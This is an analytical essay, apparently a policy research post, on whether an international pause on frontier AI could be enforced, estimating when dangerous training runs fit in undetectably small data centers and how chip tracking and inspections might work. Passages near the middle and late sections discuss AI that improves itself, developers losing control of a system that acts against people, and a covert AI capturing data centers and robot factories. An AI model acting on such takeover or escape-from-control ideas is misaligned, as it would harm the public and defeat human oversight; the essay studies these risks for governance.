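Epoch AI found in 2025 that one top gaming chip, costing under $2,500, could run models that matched the world's best models of six to twelve months earlier. In July 2025, for example, a small model from the Chinese developer Qwen scored 53 on an index of AI tests, compared with 52 for OpenAI's o1 when it came out eight months earlier. The real lag may be longer, because developers of small models often tune them to popular tests.

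The gaming chip only runs the model. Training takes far more computation, and one H100 would need about 80 years to complete even 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers also often distill small models from large ones, so the existence of a small model doesn't show that anyone could have trained it from scratch at a small site.

The price of running a model is just as poor a guide to training. According to *The Price of Progress* (2025), the price of reaching a given score on AI tests falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. That rate is close to the estimates for training compute, but it also reflects better chips and economic forces such as competition.

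Chips' ability to run models is also improving faster than their operations per second suggest. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The first measure accounts for memory and the links between chips. Some of this gain probably carries over to training, because running the model to produce attempts at problems takes up much of the time in reinforcement learning.

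The distinction affects what treaty inspectors can hope to prevent. Once a dangerous model's files have leaked, a violator needs only enough hardware to run it. The third premise concerns the earlier stage, when a violator still has to train the model.

### The crossing date

Let *F* be the 3.5×10²⁵ FLOP that a 10 MW site with 10,000 H100s performs in 100 days, and let *C* be the required compute today. If methods improve by a factor *a* each year, the required compute after *t* years is *C* ÷ *a*ᵗ. If operations per watt improve by a factor *h* each year, the site can then perform *F* × *h*ᵗ. The run fits in the site once these are equal, which gives:

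*t* = ln(*C* ÷ *F*) ÷ ln(*a* × *h*)

With *a* = 6 and *h* = 1.3, a capability that needs 10²⁷ FLOP today could be trained at a 10 MW site by the middle of 2028. After 1.6 years, better methods would have cut the requirement to about 5.4×10²⁵ FLOP, and better chips would have raised the site's output to the same figure.

The table gives the number of years from December 2026 until a run could start. The rates for methods come from the estimates above, except for *a* = 1.5, which represents an agreement that severely slows research.

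| Scenario | *a* | *h* | *C* = 10²⁶ | *C* = 10²⁷ | *C* = 10²⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast catch-up | 16 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| Central estimate | 6 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| Slow progress | 3 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 4.2 |
| Chips frozen, research unaffected | 6 | 1 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 3.2 |
| Chips frozen, research slowed | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 4.8 | 8.2 |
| Chips frozen, research slowed severely | 1.5 | 1 | 2.6 | 8.3 | 13.9 |

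With *h* = 1.4, the dates in the first three rows come at most three months earlier. At *a* = 3 they become 0.7, 2.3 and 3.9 years, and at *a* = 6 they become 0.5, 1.6 and 2.7 years.

The first three rows extrapolate the trends by less than five years, so they are more trustworthy than a forecast for the mid-2030s. However, Epoch AI warns that different statistical assumptions could change some estimates of *a* by almost a factor of ten.

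The estimate of *F* could also be somewhat wrong. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, assume that a server with eight H100s uses 10,200 watts and add 10% for the building, which makes 1.4 kW per chip and lowers *F* to about 2.5×10²⁵. If the equipment were as efficient as that at Colossus 2 and used 8-bit numbers, 10 MW of it would instead perform about 8×10²⁵ FLOP. In the central case, a run needing 10²⁷ FLOP would then fit after 1.2 years instead of 1.6. Huawei's chips need about two and a half times as much power for the same work, so a country limited to them would have to wait about five months longer than one with chips like those at Colossus 2.

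A developer can also spread a run over several sites, with some loss of efficiency, so a run too large for one 10 MW site may still escape detection.

### How an agreement changes the rates

An agreement would partly determine both *a* and *h*, although the formula treats them as facts about technology. If new chips no longer reached hidden sites, a covert project would have to keep using the chips it had when the agreement began, and *h* would fall to 1.

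Freezing the chips in a hidden site gains little time by itself, because better methods account for about seven-eighths of the yearly progress (measured in logarithms) in the central case. With the freeze, a run that needs 10²⁷ FLOP today becomes too small to detect in 1.9 years instead of 1.6. Slowing research from *a* = 6 to *a* = 2 extends this to 3.5 years even if the site keeps getting better chips, and doing both extends it to 4.8.

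If Whitfill and colleagues are right, a freeze on chips would also slow research, but the size of this effect is the weakest part of the forecast. In their basic model, they assume that software cannot keep improving itself in a feedback loop on a fixed stock of chips.

Recent evidence makes that loop a serious possibility. AP (2026) reported METR's finding that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as fast as a year earlier. IT之家 reports that McCandlish expects progress to speed up further as AI takes on more research into algorithms, even if training runs don't grow much. If methods improved twice as fast for everyone, a yearly factor of 6 would become 36, and a run needing 10²⁷ FLOP today would fit in a 10 MW site in less than 11 months. That is an extreme case, because METR's finding concerns one leading company and covers more than training methods.

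There is also some evidence for slower rates. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach examines results from NanoGPT, a public contest to train a small language model quickly. With the data and model size held fixed, algorithmic progress was about 1.6× a year. A covert project would progress faster if it could obtain improved data, which account for much of the progress in pretraining. So keeping the rate as low as 1.5× probably requires limits on sharing data as well as on experiments.

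An agreement could also speed up a covert project. Under Plan A's rule on publishing algorithmic advances, a hidden project could use everything the rest of the world discovered. LessWrong user 2001zhaozhao concluded from Anthropic's disclosure that covert projects would be easier than Plan A assumes, and that Plan A's pause therefore couldn't last as long. The conclusion is sound if inspectors rely on finding large sites. Keeping methods secret would allow a longer pause, but outsiders would then know less about how fast the required compute was falling.

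Governments might at least notice a change in the pace of AI progress by watching test scores. In simulations with synthetic data, Epoch AI could reliably detect a doubling of that pace this way within two to three months. The method needs a steady supply of new models to test, and an agreement that stopped frontier development would reduce that supply.

### The compute that dangerous capabilities need

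No one knows *C* for most of the capabilities a treaty would be meant to prevent. If no model has a capability yet, there is no training run from which to measure how much compute it requires. Once a model has it, the compute used to train that model is only an upper limit on *C*, and outsiders rarely know even that.

Anthropic's disclosure implies that if an ability of its smaller 2026 models turns out to be dangerous, *C* for that ability is at most 10²⁶ FLOP. A run to reproduce it would fit in a 10 MW site within about six months in the central case, and a nine-month run of that size would nearly fit today. IT之家 reports McCandlish as saying that an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, fell outside regulation because the rules relied only on a 10²⁶ FLOP threshold. That suggests models trained with less compute can already cause trouble regulators would want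 to know about.

Some capabilities may need far more compute. Berg and Ho estimated in July 2025 that a US national project could complete a run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027. The government has not launched a project on that scale, but the estimate is a rough guide to what a country might use if money and politics were no obstacle. If a dangerous capability needed that much compute with today's methods, the run would fit in a 10 MW site after 4.2 years in the central case and 6.4 years at *a* = 3. With frozen chips and *a* = 1.5, it would fit after 21 years.

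The accounting matters too, because regulatory frameworks often leave out the compute used for distillation and for generating synthetic data, as Epoch AI notes.

A project that starts from an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, needs less compute than one that trains from scratch. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. One draft treaty that Koopmanschap and Barten examine therefore bans further training of an existing model if that training uses more than 10²³ FLOP. About 29 H100 chips could perform that much computation in 100 days.

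Analysts can avoid some of this uncertainty by waiting until a capability first appears and measuring the power of the site that produced it. If the first run fills a campus for 100 days, and the hidden site uses similar chips at the same utilization, only the difference in power matters:

years until the run fits in 10 MW = ln(campus power ÷ 10 MW) ÷ ln(*a* × *h*)

For a 1 GW campus, this gives 2.2 years in the central case, 3.4 years at *a* = 3 and *h* = 1.3, and 11 years with frozen chips and *a* = 1.5. These periods begin only when the capability first appears. If a developer first reached it at the start of 2033 on a 2 GW campus, and methods then improved threefold a year, the run would not fit in a 10 MW site until late 2036. The third premise could therefore fail just because the capability arrives late.

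### Which input matters most

Changing the size of the run, the length of the run or the detection limit by a factor *k* moves the date by the same amount:

change in years = ln(*k*) ÷ ln(*a* × *h*)

A factor of ten shifts the date when a run becomes too small to detect by 1.1 years in the central case. With frozen chips, it shifts the date by 3.3 years at *a* = 2 and 5.7 years at *a* = 1.5. An agreement that slows progress therefore delays the date but makes it harder to predict.

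The next table starts from a capability that needs 10²⁷ FLOP today and changes one input at a time. The last row covers a project that spends two-thirds of its computing on experiments and failed attempts, a share chosen only for illustration.

| Change | No agreement (*a* = 6, *h* = 1.3) | Chips frozen, research slowed (*a* = 2, *h* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 years | 4.8 years |
| Required compute of 10²⁶ or 10²⁸ FLOP | 0.5 or 2.8 | 1.5 or 8.2 |
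| Detection limit of 100 MW or 1 MW | 0.5 or 2.8 | 1.5 or 8.2 |
| Methods improve faster or slower | 1.1 (*a* = 16) or 2.5 (*a* = 3) | 3.1 (*a* = 3) or 8.3 (*a* = 1.5) |
| Run of nine months or two years | 1.1 or 0.7 | 3.4 or 2.0 |
| A third of the site's compute goes to the final run | 2.2 | 6.4 |

Required compute affects the date most, because its plausible range is much wider than the table shows. Estimates range from 10²⁶ to 2×10²⁹ FLOP, a factor of 2,000, which moves the date by 3.7 years without an agreement and by 11 years with the slower rates. The detection limit would matter as much if it were equally uncertain, but it probably lies between 1 and 100 MW. Under an agreement, the rate of algorithmic progress has the second-largest effect. Chip efficiency matters least, since changing *h* from 1.3 to 1.4 moves the date by less than a month in the central case.

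A longer run can start earlier but takes longer to finish. Assuming the project keeps the methods and chips it started with, it finishes soonest if the run lasts 1 ÷ ln(*a* × *h*) years. This optimal length is about six months in the central case. With frozen chips (*h* = 1), it is 17 months at *a* = 2 and two and a half years at *a* = 1.5.

An operator willing to accept a longer run can therefore cancel part of the benefit of a slowdown. At *a* = 1.5, a 100-day run needing 10²⁷ FLOP today couldn't start for 8.3 years. A 2.5-year run could start after 2.8 years and finish after 5.3, early in 2032. A single hidden site would have to operate for those 2.5 years without a leak, a serious breakdown or a lucky inspection, but governments have kept secret projects going for longer.

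### Required compute and legal limits in 2035

The formula can also be solved for the largest requirement that would fit in a 10 MW site by a chosen date. The table shows the results for a 100-day run starting in mid-2035, eight and a half years from now. It leaves out the central rate of 6× a year because nobody has good reason to expect it to last that long.

| Rates until mid-2035 | Largest required compute, with today's methods, that would fit |
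|---|---|
| *a* = 3, *h* = 1.3 | 4×10³⁰ FLOP |
| *a* = 3, *h* = 1 | 4×10²⁹ FLOP |
| *a* = 2, *h* = 1 | 1×10²⁸ FLOP |
| *a* = 1.5, *h* = 1 | 1×10²⁷ FLOP |

Even at the slowest rates, a 10 MW site could match a run twice the size of Grok 4's. If *a* = 3 and chips don't improve, the site could complete a run that today would take twice the compute of Berg and Ho's imagined national project.

Even without these trends, a violator could already exceed the limits in some proposed treaties at a site too small for outsiders to find reliably. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals that limit total training compute. One bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP and another above 10²⁵. Runs at those limits need about 0.3 MW and 3 MW, respectively, for 100 days.

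The other two ban training above 10²⁷ FLOP and cap the speed of a computing cluster, at 10¹⁹ operations per second in one and 10²⁰ in the other. At 16-bit precision, these caps equal the peak speed of 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. The lower cap almost exactly matches the 10 MW detection limit, which would help inspectors find clusters that exceed the cap. But a cluster just under it could legally perform 3.5×10²⁵ FLOP every 100 days, which would be enough to train increasingly capable models as methods improved.

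The third premise is therefore likely to hold for any capability that frontier developers can reach in the next few years. The crossing would come after 2035 only if the capability needed well over 10²⁷ FLOP with today's methods and an agreement slowed research as well as the supply of chips. With *a* = 2 and frozen chips, the capability would have to need more than 10²⁸ FLOP, about 20 times the compute used for Grok 4.

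## Whether danger lies at a fixed level or in a lead over others

By the time a run fits in a 10 MW building, the largest developers will have trained much stronger models. The fourth premise is that a model trained in that building will still be dangerous. Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis depends on this assumption. They reason that inspectors must control any computing sufficient to break an agreement, and that more people will have enough as the amount required falls. In an online summary, *Is a pause enforceable?* (2026), they write that a pause seems enforceable as long as a run needs a site above their detection limit. This condition does not depend on how much computing everyone else has.

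Some people think a model is dangerous only while it is ahead of the models others have. On their view, a model that is alarming in 2028 will be harmless in 2035, because every likely victim will have a better one.

### Two effects of the same progress

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, show how one trend can support both views. They write a model's performance as:

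performance = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(investment))

Here *f*ₕ turns dollars into operations, and *f*ₐ turns operations into performance. Because both improve every year, a given level of performance costs less and more actors can reach it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. Their performance effect is that a given investment also buys more performance, so the actors who spend the most gain abilities that nobody has had before.

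The access effect can be strong. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. But anyone with $1,000 to spend in 2021 could train a better classifier than the 2017 one.

Pilz and colleagues drew their curves as illustrations and didn't measure the slopes. A simpler version of the earlier crossing-date formula gives a rough scale. If one developer has *R* times as much compute as another and both use the same methods, the smaller one can match the larger one's present model after:

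lag in years = ln(*R*) ÷ ln(*a*)

A developer with a hundredth of the compute of a larger one lags it by 2.6 years at *a* = 6 and by 6.6 years at *a* = 2. If both keep their compute constant, the smaller developer never catches up, but it eventually reaches every level the larger one has passed.

The real gap may be wider, because leading developers have raised their spending faster than others and keep their best methods secret. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023.

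The gap between leaders and others can also close. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and bigger budgets have barely improved them since. Pilz and colleagues call this a performance ceiling. Leaders who reach one stop pulling ahead, while others keep getting closer to them. So for any particular danger, it matters whether attackers stop benefiting from greater abilities beyond some level, and whether defenders can still use abilities above that level.

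### Biological weapons

Help with biological weapons is the danger that comes closest to depending on a fixed level of capability, since people will be about as easy to infect in 2035 as in 2028. Once a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, the novice doesn't need a better model, and the instructions work just as well if someone else has one.

A lead may not protect defenders either. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. They think some areas, including biotechnology, may favor attackers so heavily that letting the capability spread is an unacceptable risk. Governments could still reduce the danger by screening orders for synthetic DNA or stockpiling masks and vaccines, but these measures have to cover whole populations, and an attacker needs to find only one gap.

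Some of this danger may not require a large run. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, which a single H100 could perform in less than three days. Pilz and colleagues worry that similar design tools could be crucial to weapons development, although they expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in large general-purpose models. A treaty that limits large runs can delay those models but not specialized tools of AlphaFold's size.

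### Cyberattack

A model that finds security flaws is useful to an attacker only while the flaws remain unpatched. If software companies run a stronger model over their own code first, a weaker model in a hidden data center will find much less to exploit. Defenders also benefit from having more chips, because they could run more copies of a model even if models stopped getting better at finding flaws.

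The danger from a given model therefore shrinks as defenses improve, but only for those who install them. An old model is still just as effective against a hospital that hasn't updated its systems since the model came out. The fourth premise fails here only if defenders have better models than the attacker's and the time and staff to act on what those models find.

### Military and economic advantage

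Military and economic advantage is relative. In what Pilz and colleagues call zero-sum competition, such as stock trading or a lawsuit, a slight edge over the opponent can bring outsized rewards, and even an excellent model may bring none if the opponent's is slightly better. A covert project with capabilities from five years earlier would gain little if its rivals had kept advancing. It would also struggle to use its model openly, because an unexplained product or weapon would draw attention to the project.

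It is less clear how large a lead would have to be to pose a danger. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), a critique on LessWrong, puts the American lead over China at perhaps eight months and doubts that this would bring across-the-board dominance, since China leads in batteries, electricity generation and industrial robots. If eight months isn't decisive, a covert project would need a longer lead, or a capability that turned a short lead into lasting control.

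### AI that improves itself

Many people expect AI research to be that capability. An AI system that could do the whole job of an AI researcher could help build a better successor, which could do the same. People disagree about whether this danger lies at a fixed level or in a lead over others, because it resembles biological weapons in one respect and military advantage in another.

Automated research looks like a fixed danger level because a project that reaches it no longer needs much from outside. The project could continue to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at everything, on the chips it already has.

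Danger may lie in a lead over others because AI systems that do research also need chips. Pilz and colleagues note that large investors could deploy more and better automated workers, and so improve their own efficiency faster than anyone else. A project with 1/200 of the chips could run about 1/200 as many of these workers and experiments.

Much of the disagreement is about whether research needs large experiments, as Whitfill and colleagues assume. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), one commenter thinks researchers will probably discover and publish a learning method so efficient that an AI could become superhuman on modest hardware. Another considers this unlikely because about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If the first commenter is right, a small project could overtake a large one with a single idea, so relative size would offer little protection.

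Replying to a similar worry under the review *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), the scenario's writers said they think sudden improvements that work with far less compute than the frontier uses have been rare. People have thought about brain-like designs for a long time without success. That record is reasonable evidence about human researchers, but weaker evidence about a period in which thousands of AI systems could try the same ideas, which is the period the argument concerns.

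If developers lose control of an AI system and it acts against people's interests, it hardly matters whether they were ahead of others. Stronger systems elsewhere might contain it, but only if their owners could trust them. Pilz and colleagues group inherently uncontrollable models with attacks that defenders can't stop, and advise governments to prepare to restrict both before they spread.

Whether the danger of self-improvement lies at a fixed level or in a lead over others therefore seems to depend on what everyone else is doing. A small covert program is probably far behind while others run large, well-supervised research programs, but if they have stopped, no one is ahead of it.

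### How much warning the frontier gives

Because of the performance effect, the largest developers usually reach a dangerous capability before anyone else, so governments can learn about it from them and prepare. Developers would test each new model for dangerous abilities, report what they found, and use the strongest models to build defenses before weaker actors caught up. Pilz and colleagues think the success of these measures depends on how much time passes between a capability's discovery and its spread.

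On the earlier estimates, a capability that first appears on a 1 GW campus could be reproduced at a 10 MW site two or three years later. That is long enough to patch most important software, but short for developing, testing and manufacturing a new vaccine, and very short for changing how every DNA supplier in the world checks its orders.

One commenter on *AI 2040* argued against a pause on the grounds that early warning is valuable. The commenter wrote that a much larger model's abilities are hard to foresee, and that problems are easier to solve once people can see them. Government vetting and efforts like Anthropic's Project Glasswing would, in the commenter's view, let people study each new model, perhaps with a small delay before its public release.

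But the warning might never come. Pilz and colleagues note that developers may not discover everything their models can do, and that some dangerous abilities may become apparent only once many people, possibly including malicious ones, have access. A developer might also keep quiet about a dangerous ability for commercial reasons.

A follower can also catch up much sooner than the compute figures suggest, because it doesn't have to train anything if the leader publishes the model's files or a spy steals them. Open-weight models are only about four months behind closed ones, so defenders may have months rather than years to prepare.

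If a pause stopped all compliant developers below some capability, a covert project could be the first to reach it, and nobody outside that project would get any warning.

### Plan A's case for relative size

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, made the strongest case for relative size in July 2026. Its scenario *AI 2040* recommends an agreement called Plan A, which the United States and China reach in 2029. Both countries move their AI chips into data centers that the other side can audit, and all AI research becomes public. Dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier. Alexander (2026), a contributor to the scenario, writes in the blog post *Introducing Plan A* that the two governments then raise a shared ceiling on capability. In the mid-2030s they pause at about the level of the best human experts. Superintelligence comes only in 2040, after years of safety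 work.

The plan allows for inspectors missing some chips. If China starts diverting chips a year before the agreement and does it competently, the AI Futures Project estimates that the covert project would hold between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute when the agreement begins (an 80% interval), without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The estimate doesn't account for the chance that someone finds the project later. In the scenario, the world has the equivalent of about 200 million H100s at the start of 2029, so the covert project would have the equivalent of 200,000 to 2.8 million. Alexander uses 1.5%, just above the top of the interval.

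In one branch of the scenario, China hides about 500,000 H100-equivalents. Whether that is a small project depends on what one compares it with.

| Compared with | A covert project of 500,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| World AI compute in the scenario | 0.25% |
| Compute used for AI research in the scenario, about half of the total | 0.5% |
| Training compute of Grok 4 | 3.5 times as much in every 100 days |
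| Loosest compute limit in the proposed treaties, 10²⁷ FLOP | 1.7 times the limit in every 100 days |
| A 10 MW site | More than 40 such sites at the efficiency of Colossus 2 |

The AI Futures Project isn't very worried because of the figures in the first two rows, but the figures in the next two would worry someone concerned about a fixed threshold. This project is enormous by the standards of late 2026 and can complete seventeen runs of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days.

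In *AI 2040*, the world reaches superintelligence in 2031 if there is no agreement, a year after the pause would have taken full effect. With an agreement, a covert project seems to need until about 2044. One reader asked why a year of work should take the covert project more than ten years when all the research is public. A member of the team replied that compute is a key driver of progress and the covert project has far less of it. The dates would make sense if the speed of research rose with the square root of compute. The world's research effort has 200 times as many chips as the covert project, and the square root of 200 is about 14, so a year of the world's work would take the covert project about 14 years. This rule is plausible, but nobody has tested it over such a wide range.

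The team also expects that a covert project would struggle to use the legal expert-level AI systems for its research, because their operators monitor what users ask them to do. In a reply under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the team says such a project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading laboratories had before the deal. They estimate around a 10% chance that the project reaches the level of top human experts undetected before 2040. They put the chance that the whole agreement dissolves or seriously degrades by then much higher, at about 50%.

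### Public algorithms and smaller runs

The most common objection to these estimates is that Plan A would publish the ideas a covert project lacks. In the scenario, a Chinese company gets promising results in 2031 in continual learning, which would let AI systems pick up new skills while they work. Everyone can read about it, and the scenario calls the breakthrough "a huge gift" to any covert project. The American president and Xi Jinping argue and eventually agree to ban the technique, but by then a covert project would already have the idea. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A's agreement has no procedure for such disputes beyond bargaining and threats.

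The AI Futures Project's Plan A is meant to get most of its progress from larger training runs and to hold back new methods, because algorithms, unlike chips, leak to covert projects. Publication helps hold back new methods, since companies have less reason to pay for discoveries that competitors can copy at once. But a podcast host reported in the comments that Romeo Dean, one of the plan's authors, had agreed that the main part of the slowdown must come from regulation. Another commenter doubts that regulators could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two.

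The lag formula shows how much depends on whether danger lies at a fixed level or in a lead over others. It can be applied to a hypothetical covert project that has a thirtieth of a leading laboratory's compute and gets all the new methods but no new chips.

| Yearly improvement in methods | Years until the project can match the laboratory's models from the start of the deal |
|---|---|
| 6× (no slowdown) | 1.9 |
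| 2.4× (half the speed) | 3.8 |
| 1.5× (severe slowdown) | 8.4 |

These figures don't contradict Plan A's estimate of more than a decade, which is for a harder goal, gaining a decisive advantage over the rest of the world. But the covert project would reach the starting level well before 2040 in every row. If that level was already dangerous in itself, the project would be dangerous despite its small share of world compute.

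In the thread that backslashN started, 2001zhaozhao objected to Plan A because Anthropic's disclosure about its training compute suggested that frontier models need less compute than people had thought and that algorithmic advances come more easily. If every developer needs less compute, a covert project can reach any fixed level sooner, but its share of the world's compute and its lag behind the leaders don't change. Faster algorithmic progress does shorten the lag. The disclosure should therefore mainly worry people who think danger lies at a fixed level. Only the point about algorithmic advances, the less certain of the two, weakens Plan A by the plan's own standard.

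The plan's supporters accept that relative size can't protect anyone forever. Alexander writes that once someone can train a dangerous AI on academic-grade hardware, agreements between countries that don't trust each other become impossible, because anyone could be hiding a few supercomputers. Alexander thinks the plan has a few decades before this becomes pressing, but it may have less. A well-funded university could afford a cluster of 1,000 H100s. Even if methods only doubled in efficiency each year, a run that needs 10²⁷ FLOP today would fit on that cluster in about 8 years, and one that needs 10²⁹ FLOP in about 15. A commenter on *AI 2040* suggested that the plan's main alarm should be evidence that frontier AI no longer needs large amounts of compute.

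### When everyone else has stopped

An agreement that stops frontier development sets a legal ceiling on performance. Developers who comply no longer benefit from the performance effect, but a project that ignored the ceiling could exceed it. The access effect continues for everyone, because methods keep improving at some rate. One reader of *AI 2040* argued that if development were paused at the level of Claude Mythos, Chinese developers would presumably keep going until they had their own Mythos, and that if the deal then collapsed, dozens of laboratories would be in a position to build superintelligence instead of one or two.

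The same 100,000 hidden chips therefore mean very different things under different agreements.

| Agreement | What others do | Position of a project with 100,000 hidden H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Managed growth, as in Plan A | Train larger models on 200 million H100-equivalents or more | Has 0.05% of the world's compute and falls further behind |
| Freeze on training | Keep using existing models | Passes a frontier frozen at 10²⁸ FLOP after 4.8 years at *a* = 2, or 8.3 years at *a* = 1.5 |
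| Shutdown, with chips and factories destroyed | Run almost no AI | May have the most capable AI in the world from the start |

A freeze leaves defenders with the strongest permitted models and all the chips they need to run them, which would be a good defense against cyberattack for several years. In a shutdown, even an old model could find flaws that nobody else had the tools to look for. The danger from biological weapons changes least, because a project of this size can perform 3.5×10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days under any of the three agreements, and the growth of everyone else's data centers doesn't reduce that amount.

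A member of the AI Futures Project used the same number to argue against destroying the chip supply chain. Under Plan A, 100,000 chips wouldn't give a covert project much strategic advantage, but after a shutdown they might. By 2040 such a project might have cut the compute it needed by a factor of ten or a hundred. It could then be a few years from automating AI research while diplomats were still discussing how to restart development safely, and superintelligence would likely follow within a few more years.

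The commenter who had proposed the shutdown replied that AI chips probably break after about five years of use, and that a covert project couldn't buy new ones. Countries that had just destroyed their own chip factories would obviously be serious, so a government would expect them to bomb any secret site they discovered. The commenter put the chance that spies would uncover such a site at over 70%. The commenter's most important point was that a powerful AI would have little to take over in a world without advanced chips and robots. It would have to build up an industry first, which others would see. Under Plan A, by contrast, a covert project that got ahead could aim to capture a few percent of the enormous data centers, robot factories and drone forces that the agreement had allowed to grow.

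The point about worn-out chips fits the figures in the table, because a project that had to wait 4.8 years for better methods would start its run on hardware near the end of its life, unless it had kept some in storage. The point about visible industry is convincing for military conquest but less so for making a pathogen, which takes only a small laboratory. Both sides are guessing about the chance of discovery.

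*Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* reports that Davidson compares the plan's growing stock of chips to dry tinder. If the agreement broke down, companies and governments could turn hundreds of millions of chips to unrestricted research at once. Plan A would address this risk by placing the data centers where each side could destroy the other's, so that neither would gain by leaving. A shutdown would leave no such stock. The commenter who favors a shutdown estimates that rebuilding the supply chain and training advanced models again would take 10 to 20 years, which would leave time to negotiate another agreement.

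The choice of agreement therefore determines how small a project inspectors have to find. Under managed growth, missing a project with 100,000 chips would be strategically tolerable. A project that size draws about 100 MW, well above the estimated detection limit unless its operators split it up. Under an agreement like the one MIRI proposes, which would halt frontier training, inspectors would need to find much smaller projects. If the frontier were frozen at 10²⁷ FLOP, a project with only 10,000 chips, right at the detection limit, could pass the frontier after the same 4.8 years.

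## Whether counting chips or restricting research can replace finding buildings

A hidden data center may look like its neighbors, but governments can try to control the supply of chips from factories, the money that buys them, the people who run them, and the knowledge needed to train a model. The fifth premise is that these controls will fail too, so nothing will stop a threshold-level run in a building that outside observers can't find.

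### Three tasks for inspectors

Koopmanschap and Barten derive their three tasks for inspectors from the principle that someone must control computing wherever there is enough of it to break an agreement.

| Task | Inspectors succeed if | Effect of falling required compute |
|---|---|---|
| Keep monitored chips compliant | No monitored facility breaks the agreement | Costs rise, but monitoring each chip still works |
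| Stop untracked acquisition | Every new chip goes to a monitored facility | Small thefts matter more, and secret chip factories eventually become feasible |
| Find hidden capacity | No hidden group of chips is large enough for a violation | Sites become too ordinary to recognize |

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that only the search for hidden capacity fails. If inspectors can't establish what monitored chips are doing, they can have the power cut. If they lose track of new chips, governments can halt production at the few factories that make them. Both measures are drastic, but they work no matter how small the forbidden run is. Inspectors have no such fallback for hidden chips, because nobody can switch off chips without knowing where they are.

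How long inspectors must search for hidden capacity also depends on how well they track new chips. If they track every new chip, they need to search only once, when the agreement begins, because the hidden stock can't grow afterward. Otherwise, they have to keep searching for as long as the agreement lasts.

This argument covers only what is technically possible. Koopmanschap and Barten leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty obstacles, and don't model how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement at home. Cutting the power is a reliable fallback only if a government is willing to idle data centers worth tens of billions of dollars on a suspicion. Their ranking is sound, but the first two tasks are less secure than the ranking makes them look.

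### Following new chips from the factory

The argument for tracking chips is that few companies can make them. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, produces almost all of the most advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the memory, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

The most detailed plan for using this bottleneck is MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a complete draft treaty with commentary. Inspectors would follow each chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation in a declared facility. Owners would give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and any factory that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making them.

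A 1987 arms control treaty on medium-range missiles offers a partial precedent. It let American and Soviet inspectors watch the gates of former missile factories for thirteen years, and weigh or x-ray any vehicle large enough to carry a missile. AI chips are so much smaller that a van could carry hundreds of them. If the world's factories made ten million chips a year and one in a thousand went missing, a covert project would gain 10,000 a year, enough to fill a site at the 10 MW detection limit.

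China also makes its own AI chips, such as Huawei's Ascend line. When an American company sells chips abroad, outsiders can count them from its sales records, which the buyer's government doesn't control. The only count of chips that China both makes and uses comes from inside China, so the agreement would need foreign inspectors in Chinese factories from the first day.

Secret chip factories are a more distant problem. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build one for frontier chips today. They expect building one to become easier as the required compute falls and simpler chips suffice, but a chip factory will still be larger and easier to spot than the data center it supplies.

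Consumer chips could undermine tracking sooner. Koopmanschap and Barten leave them out of their analysis, although they warn that better methods could move dangerous training onto such hardware. Scher and colleagues count a cluster's total speed regardless of chip type, so a room full of gaming chips would fall under their rules. This would be hard to enforce because retailers sell these chips to the public without recording where they go. If five gaming chips match one H100, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days needs about 1,450 gaming chips, and a real run would need more because they have less memory and slower links than AI chips. Consumer chips are therefore a plausible way to train a model that needs 10²³ FLOP, but are poorly suited to training one that needs 10²⁶.

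### The chips that nobody has located

Tracking new chips does not cover those already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten used Epoch AI's data to account for the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. The table assumes that every chip in a located facility also has a known owner.

| What the public data show | Chips | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Owner and facility | 3.0 million | 15% |
| Owner but not facility | 12.7 million | 63% |
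| Only that the chips are in Chinese hands | 1.1 million | 6% |
| Smaller or unknown owners elsewhere | 3.4 million | 17% |

Epoch AI has since located far more, but more chips still have a known owner than a known location. This is not alarming for the 12.7 million chips with a known owner, because governments can order companies such as Google or Microsoft to say where their chips are, and then send someone to count them.

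The 4.5 million chips in the last two rows are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave around a million with no known owner. They treat that as a rough upper bound on the largest possible hidden cluster. If all were H100s and one project held them, they could perform 3.5×10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days. More likely, they belong to thousands of small buyers who never had a reason to announce a purchase. Even so, a state could hide 30,000 chips in a gap many times that size.

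A registry would therefore have to be extremely accurate to rule out small runs:

largest permissible gap = chips needed for the forbidden run ÷ chips in the world

| Run to rule out, in 100 days | H100s needed | Largest permissible gap in the registry |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 29,000 | 0.14% |
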